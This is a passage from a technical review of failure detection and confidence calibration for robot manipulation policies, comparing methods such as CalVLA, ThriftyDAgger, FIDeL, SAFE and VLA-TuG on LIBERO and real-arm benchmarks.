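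However, the comparison also changes the loss function. The usual training minimised a logarithmic loss, while the new method minimised squared error, which is closer to what the Brier score measures. Rankings also improved less consistently than probabilities. AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.68 on new Franka tasks, but fell from 0.69 to 0.65 for OpenVLA on new LIBERO tasks.

### Training the policy to be less confident when it fails

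In *CalVLA*, Godwin (2026) tried to avoid the need for a separate predictor by changing the policy's own confidence. The method pairs a moment from a successful rollout with one from a failed rollout of the same task, each about the same fraction of the way through. Training then adjusts some of OpenVLA's weights until its confidence in its action is at least 0.2 higher at the moment from the successful rollout.

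On 100 test rollouts of LIBERO's long tasks, the original policy's confidence had an AUROC of 0.4485, so it tended to be slightly higher on rollouts that failed. After training, the AUROC averaged 0.7392 over three repetitions. Godwin also summarised confidence differently, but most of the gain remained with the original summary, which gave 0.7327.

A much simpler method, a linear classifier on the unchanged policy's features, came close to CalVLA. Its AUROC was 0.6436, and the 95% interval for CalVLA's advantage ran from −0.01 to 0.20. The classifier also did not change the robot's behaviour, whereas the average success rate fell from 58% to 55% after CalVLA's training. That drop is too small to be conclusive with 100 rollouts, but changing the weights that choose the actions could plausibly have caused it. Godwin did not test whether the new confidence values worked as probabilities. There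 is little reason to expect that they would, because the training rewards only putting the values in the right order with a sufficient gap.

### Calibration on new tasks and robots

Failure probabilities depend on both how often the policy fails and how the score ranks rollouts, so they degrade more easily than rankings when conditions change. In the temporal-difference experiments, the Brier score was worse on new tasks than on known ones in every row of the table.

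Rankings can transfer better. Tang and colleagues tuned their method on one LIBERO suite and applied it unchanged to three others. Its AUROC on those three was 0.780, 0.819 and 0.715, compared with 0.793, 0.811 and 0.838 when it was tuned on each suite separately. But all four suites use the same simulated robot.

Huang, Gu and colleagues reported small calibration errors for VLAConf on altered versions of LIBERO, averaging 0.020 and 0.043 for π0.5 on two benchmarks. But they refitted Platt scaling for each altered suite, using labelled rollouts from that suite. The results therefore show that VLAConf can be recalibrated after a change, but not whether the old calibration would have remained accurate.

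Even recalibration can fail without the average showing it. With reworded instructions, π0.5 failed 3.4% of the time, and VLAConf's ECE and Brier score were both 0.034. These three figures would match if VLAConf had given every rollout, including the failures, a success probability of almost 1. Its logarithmic loss, which heavily penalises confident mistakes, was also very high.

On a real Franka arm, VLAConf's probabilities were no better than a constant prediction equal to each task's success rate:

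| Task | Successes | VLAConf's Brier score | Constant prediction's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cup on a table | 48 of 50 | 0.053 | 0.038 |
| Put a duck in a cooker | 43 of 53 | 0.155 | 0.153 |
| Fold a towel | 24 of 48 | 0.271 | 0.250 |

The constant has an advantage because it uses the exact success rate, which nobody knows beforehand. Still, these scores do not support the claim by Huang, Gu and colleagues that their signal is informative on the real robot. They report no AUROC for the real tasks, so VLAConf may still have ranked the rollouts well.

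None of these studies fitted a calibration on one robot and tested it on another. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) warns that success on held-out LIBERO rollouts would not establish transfer to physical sensors or other robots. It also warns that simulated tests can overstate performance if the calibration and test rollouts start from identical states. For now, anyone who moves a monitor to a new robot has to collect outcomes on that robot, including failures. A small sample gives only a rough estimate. For example, five failures in 50 rollouts are compatible with a true failure rate of about 3% to 22%.

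## Familiar states that fail and unfamiliar states that do not

Some false alarms and missed failures happen because a score measures familiarity badly, and a better embedding or a larger ensemble might prevent them. Others happen even when the score is right, because a state can be familiar and dangerous or unfamiliar and harmless. A perfect novelty detector would still make these errors:

| State | Likely outcome | Example | Perfect novelty detector |
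|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Success | The gripper carries a ring through empty space, as in every demonstration | Correctly silent |
| Familiar | Failure | The ring has caught on the side of the cylinder it should slide over | Missed failure |
| Unfamiliar | Success | Somebody walks past in the background | False alarm |
| Unfamiliar | Failure | The robot has dropped its soldering iron | Correct alarm |

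A finer score might detect that the caught ring is slightly out of place. But by a fine enough standard, almost every state is new. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) point out in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that only the training examples are indisputably familiar. A finer score therefore flags more small differences, whether or not they matter.

### Detecting novelty and detecting errors

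Guérin and colleagues distinguish out-of-distribution detection, which aims to reject every input unlike the training data, from error detection, which aims to reject the inputs that one particular network gets wrong. They call the inputs it gets wrong "out-of-model-scope". Researchers often treat the two aims as one, but retraining the network on the same data can change which inputs it gets wrong without changing which inputs are unlike the data. Designers can use the same scores for both aims, but they test those scores differently for each.

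To measure how much perfect novelty detection would help image classifiers, the researchers simulated it by rejecting exactly the test images they knew came from outside the training distribution, then counted the errors that remained. One classifier correctly classified 93.7% of ordinary test images and 55.2% of the same images with the brightness tripled. With 1,000 images of each kind, a perfect novelty detector rejects all the bright ones, including 552 that the classifier got right, and accepts all the ordinary ones, including 63 that it got wrong. The detector therefore catches 88% of the errors, but more than half of its rejections are unnecessary.

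The simulation covered 54 combinations of data and network. In the 18 that used new kinds of object, perfect novelty detection caught a median of below 93% of errors. It raised no false alarms in these cases, because a classifier can't be right about an object it has no label for. With robots, false alarms are possible, since a policy may well succeed in grasping an object it has never encountered. With blurred, brightened or deliberately manipulated images, perfect novelty detection missed more errors and rejected many correct answers.

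Which of six real monitors looked best also depended on whether the aim was to detect novelty or errors, so a designer who chooses a monitor for how well it detects novelty may not get the one that detects the most errors. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies the same distinction to vision-based landing and treats novelty as, at best, a rough proxy for error.

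As a simple improvement, Guérin and colleagues also suggest fitting the monitor without the training examples that the network gets wrong. One of their networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. For a monitor that draws boxes around the training features, leaving out misclassified images raised the average share of errors detected from 75% to 77%, with almost no change in the share of alarms that were correct. A robot's monitor could similarly be fitted without the demonstrated states where the policy's action is far from the expert's.

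### Narrow passages and a separate estimate of risk

One kind of familiar but dangerous state is the bottleneck, where the task itself leads close to failure. *ThriftyDAgger* gives two examples, bringing a fork to somebody's mouth and placing an object on a shelf without disturbing its neighbours. The demonstrations may contain many such moments, so ensemble members agree there, but a small error is enough to cause failure.

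The method therefore estimates risk separately from novelty. It trains a network Q to predict whether the robot will reach the goal if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy π:

risk(s, a) = 1 − Q(s, a)

The training target for Q is 1 if s is a goal state; otherwise it is γ · Q(s′, π(s′)), where s′ is the next state and γ is slightly below 1. Each prediction moves towards the next one, as in the temporal-difference training of failure predictors. The training data include both the robot's own attempts and the human's actions. Training also requires a way to recognise when the robot has reached the goal.

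The factor γ makes this estimate differ from the probability of failure. With γ = 0.99, a state from which the robot is certain to succeed has a risk of 0.63 if success is 100 steps away and about 0.10 if it is ten steps away. The estimate can therefore be high early in a long task merely because the goal is far away. The researchers need it only to separate risky states from others.

The robot asks for help if

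novelty(s) > δ or risk(s, π(s)) > β

where novelty is the variance of an ensemble's actions, averaged over the parts of the action. Both thresholds come from a budget. If the supervisor is willing to be interrupted on 1% of steps, δ and β are the values that novelty and risk exceeded in 1% of the states the robot has visited. Since each signal has its own 1%, requests can reach about 2% in total. In the main experiment, novelty triggered requests on 1.15% of steps and risk on 0.79%. A budget limits the supervisor's work but doesn't set an acceptable level of danger, because the riskiest 1% of states exceed the threshold whether the policy fails often or hardly ever.

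The "or" in the rule also protects against errors in Q. Training constrains Q only near the states in its data, so its output in a very different state could be wrongly high or low. A novel state triggers a request whatever Q predicts. The risk estimate affects the decision only in familiar states, where it should be more reliable because Q was trained on similar cases. The same concern applies when the human returns control, which requires the robot's proposed action to be close to the human's and the risk to be below its median over past states, a much stricter limit than the one for requesting help.

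### The peg-insertion experiment

The researchers tested the method on a simulated arm that has to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. Both the grasp and the threading are bottlenecks. Each policy started from 30 demonstrations, and the interactive methods then ran for 10,000 steps with a human available. The table includes versions of the method with one signal removed, as well as HG-DAgger, where the human decides when to take over.

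| Method | Successes alone | Successes with human help | Human actions per successful training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty and risk | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 43.6 |
| Novelty only | 49 of 100 | 18 of 20 | 7.8 |
| Risk only | 49 of 100 | 12 of 20 | 35.1 |
| HG-DAgger | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 20.3 |

Using both signals produced a much better policy than using either alone. But the policy trained with both also learned from more human actions, over five times as many per successful run as with novelty only. This is partly because the risk signal keeps the human in control for longer. The gain from adding risk may come from longer human corrections as much as from better-timed requests. The amount of human data explains less of the gain from adding novelty.

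The results with human help test the alarm more directly. The eight extra successes from adding the novelty signal are unlikely to be due to chance, though the two from adding the risk signal could easily be. With only the risk signal, the robot asked for help 0.33 times per successful run, compared with 1.35 times with both signals. One likely explanation is that Q's estimates were too high in unfamiliar states, a problem the novelty condition should prevent.

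In a further study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots while playing a memory card game. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks per session and the players found 33 pairs of cards. With LazyDAgger, which predicts how far the robot's action would differ from the human's, the robots completed 5.1 tasks and the players found 21 pairs. Asking for help at better moments therefore freed time for other work.

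### Filtering out harmless anomalies

A risk estimate adds alarms in familiar states. Unfamiliar but harmless states need the opposite, a way to cancel alarms. Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026) developed one in *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering*. Their examples of harmless anomalies include a fly landing on the table, stray screws in the work area and a person walking past. Their system, FIDeL, works in four steps:

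1. Before deployment, divide the demonstration images into patches and store the average features of each patch at each moment, along with their usual variation.
2. During a rollout, find the moment in the demonstrations that best matches the current image, and measure how much each patch still differs.
3. If enough patches exceed their conformal thresholds, give a vision-language model the current image, the matching demonstration image, a description of the task and a map of the unusual patches.
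4. Raise an alarm only if the model classifies the anomaly as a failure.

One study of a learned policy for soldering scored its anomaly detector twice, first counting all anomalies as correct alarms and then only real failures. The share of normal images that the detector left alone was 23% lower under the second scoring. With the filter, the system detected 85.8% of the images that showed a failure but also raised an alarm on 25.2% of the others. The filter dismissed a few real failures, and it takes considerable computation, so frequent anomalies would slow the monitor down.

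The filter can only cancel alarms, so it can't help detect dangerous states that look familiar. Rolland and colleagues give the example of a robot that must press buttons in a set order. If it presses them in the wrong order, every image may still resemble some moment in the demonstrations.

Checking whether a policy's successive plans agree can also miss failures. *FailureSpot* (2026) describes rollouts in which the plans stay very similar while the policy keeps failing at the task. Detecting such cases requires information about what failure looks like, which demonstrations of success don't provide.

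### Training a detector on failures

*SAFE* trains a small network on both successful and failed rollouts to predict failure from a VLA's internal features. The paper's motivation is that a VLA can sometimes perform tasks it was never trained on. VLAs typically succeed in 80% to 90% of attempts at known tasks and 30% to 60% of attempts at new ones. A novelty detector that predicted failure on every new task would therefore be wrong in about 30% to 60% of attempts at those tasks.

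The researchers also plotted the features of π0-FAST, a version of π0, on the ten long LIBERO tasks. Features from failed rollouts of different tasks gathered in the same region, and a rollout entered that region around the time of the error, such as when the robot dropped a pot. If failures look alike across tasks, a detector could learn from failures on some tasks and recognise them on others.

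The tests on a real Franka arm used 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks, or 780 rollouts. Three tasks at a time served as new ones. The table gives AUROC. The researchers compared all rollouts of a task over the same length of time to remove the effect of elapsed time.

| Score | Simulation, known tasks | Simulation, new tasks | Real arm, known tasks | Real arm, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
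| SAFE | 0.814 | 0.780 | 0.868 | 0.642 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.813 | 0.739 | 0.802 | 0.595 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.803 | 0.675 | 0.755 | 0.539 |
| Random network distillation | 0.746 | 0.660 | 0.620 | 0.458 |

On the real arm, SAFE's AUROC on known tasks is far above the 0.54 to 0.61 that kernel variance and ensemble scores reached within tasks in an earlier experiment. However, those earlier scores used only the first observation. On new tasks, SAFE's AUROC fell to 0.642. The researchers suggest that the real tasks were too varied for their failures to have much in common. A plot of the features showed no clear separation between successes and failures.

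The comparison is mainly between a trained classifier and simpler ways of using the same labels, because the other three scores also used the failure data. Each was an observation's distance from past successes minus its distance from past failures. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much the failure data helped. The classifier's advantage on new simulated tasks came mostly from one of the four test settings. Without that setting, SAFE averages 0.757 and the nearest-neighbour score averages 0.748.

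### Which part of a failed rollout to learn from

SAFE labels every step of a failed rollout as a failure. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* argues that most of those steps may have been normal. Its detector, like SAFE's, learns only from the outcomes of whole rollouts, but its training applies two weaker requirements: the highest score in a failed rollout should exceed the highest score in a successful one, and scores within a failed rollout should be higher on average after their sharpest rise than before it. The detector improved balanced accuracy by up to 11.7% over the best earlier classifier.

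Podolinsky and colleagues take almost the opposite view. They train their detector, VLA-TuG, to treat the steps before the mistake as examples of failure and ignore the steps after it. They reason that a detector trained on the aftermath learns to recognise failures that have already happened, when an operator needs a warning beforehand. The two views are compatible if their aims differ. The steps before a mistake help with prediction if they contain some sign of it, such as a badly aligned gripper, but only add noise if the robot was doing well until an unlucky slip.

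Training VLA-TuG requires knowing when each mistake happened. Gemini, a vision-language model, labelled that time and the type of failure from video, for about one cent per failed rollout. The simulated dataset has 3,180 labelled rollouts. Another 399 came from a real arm, and collecting them meant letting it fail 254 times.

### Results on new tasks

Podolinsky and colleagues measured the share of failures that each detector flagged at or before the mistake, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. Random scores would get at most 20%. Each cell gives the result on known tasks first, then on new ones. As in the *SAFE* experiments, the Mahalanobis score used past failures as well as successes.

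| Test | VLA-TuG | SAFE (recurrent version) | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long LIBERO tasks, π0.5 | 75.1 → 47.9 | 75.5 → 34.9 | 85.7 → 40.2 |
| Long LIBERO tasks, GR00T | 70.5 → 47.4 | 74.1 → 51.2 | 70.7 → 29.2 |
| LIBERO-X, new tasks | 67.9 → 40.2 | 64.6 → 40.4 | 69.6 → 30.6 |
| LIBERO-X, new combinations | 67.0 → 47.0 | 64.7 → 41.2 | 64.4 → 22.3 |
| LIBERO-X, new skills | 67.8 → 39.0 | 62.5 → 30.1 | 71.2 → 15.9 |
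| Real arm | 47.6 → 25.8 | 44.5 → 25.1 | 43.0 → 19.6 |

(LIBERO-X is a more varied set of simulated tasks. A new skill is a whole type of movement, such as pushing a button, that was missing from the detector's training data.)

The simple distance often matched the trained networks on known tasks. Every detector lost much of its accuracy on new tasks, though the trained networks generally kept more of it. Within LIBERO-X, VLA-TuG's advantage over SAFE was greatest for new skills. On the real arm, however, all three detectors were close to chance on new tasks.

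Labelled failures also make it possible to set a lower bound on early detections, which can't be done with successes alone. Podolinsky and colleagues look for a threshold that, with 90% confidence, keeps false alarms below one limit and early detections above another. If no threshold qualifies, the method returns none, which happened in 4 to 7 of 14 simulated runs, depending on the limit. In the other runs, both limits always held on known tasks. On new tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40% to 86% of those runs, while ordinary conformal thresholds met theirs in at most 21% of runs. Each run on the real arm had only 12 to 14 successful rollouts for calibration, too few to support both limits.

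A designer who knows both limits and the overall failure rate can also calculate the minimum share of alarms that are real. In the simulated tests this minimum ranged from 58% to 71%, but about 58% of the rollouts failed, so raising an alarm on every rollout would have matched the lower figure. If only 5% of rollouts failed, the minimum would be only 9% under the same limits that gave 71%.

Changes to known tasks also cause problems for detectors. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested SAFE on a real arm with clutter, new objects, new tasks and different lighting. They measured its F1 score, averaged over nine thresholds. F1 is high only if a detector finds most failures and most of its alarms are correct. With π0, SAFE scored 0.41, while raising an alarm on every rollout scored 0.73. Constant alarms score well on this measure when most rollouts fail, but they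 would be useless in practice. With π0-FAST, SAFE scored 0.75 and constant alarms scored 0.77.

Rajaprakash and colleagues address this by adding rollouts with distracting objects and reworded instructions to the training and calibration data, which raised SAFE's F1 score to 0.54 with π0 and 0.81 with π0-FAST. They also found that a detector trained on such rollouts in simulation and calibrated on real ones did better than one trained on real rollouts alone. Simulation could supply some of the failures that are impractical to collect on a robot, as long as the simulated failures resemble the real ones.

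### When there are no failures to learn from

Seligmann and colleagues note that failures can be unsafe to collect. Failures are also scarce when the policy is good. Collecting 30 failures on one task, as in the *SAFE* experiments, takes about 60 rollouts if the policy fails half the time, but about 3,000 if it fails 1% of the time.

A designer can build a familiarity score without examples of failure, and the score takes less work to update than a failure detector when the policy changes. If retraining changes the policy's embeddings, the designer can run the new policy over the old demonstrations and store the new embeddings. A failure detector that uses those embeddings also needs them for failed rollouts, and the old failures may no longer be typical because the new policy makes different mistakes.

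Familiarity scores also have an advantage when a failure is unlike any labelled one. A detector trained on missed grasps and dropped objects has no examples of a loose camera or a leaking bottle, so its output for them could be high or low. A score based on distance from normal operation may still rise, if the embedding represents the difference. However, it also gives a false alarm when something equally strange is harmless.

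Once failures accumulate, a detector trained on them can take over on the tasks they cover. It still needs a check that its inputs resemble its training data, just as *ThriftyDAgger* relies on its risk estimate only in familiar states. If the detector has learned only from failures at stacking and the robot is asked to push a button, the novelty score should trigger a warning even if the predicted risk is low. The data used to compute that score should include the detector's training rollouts, both failed and successful, because a state can be familiar to the policy but new to the detector.
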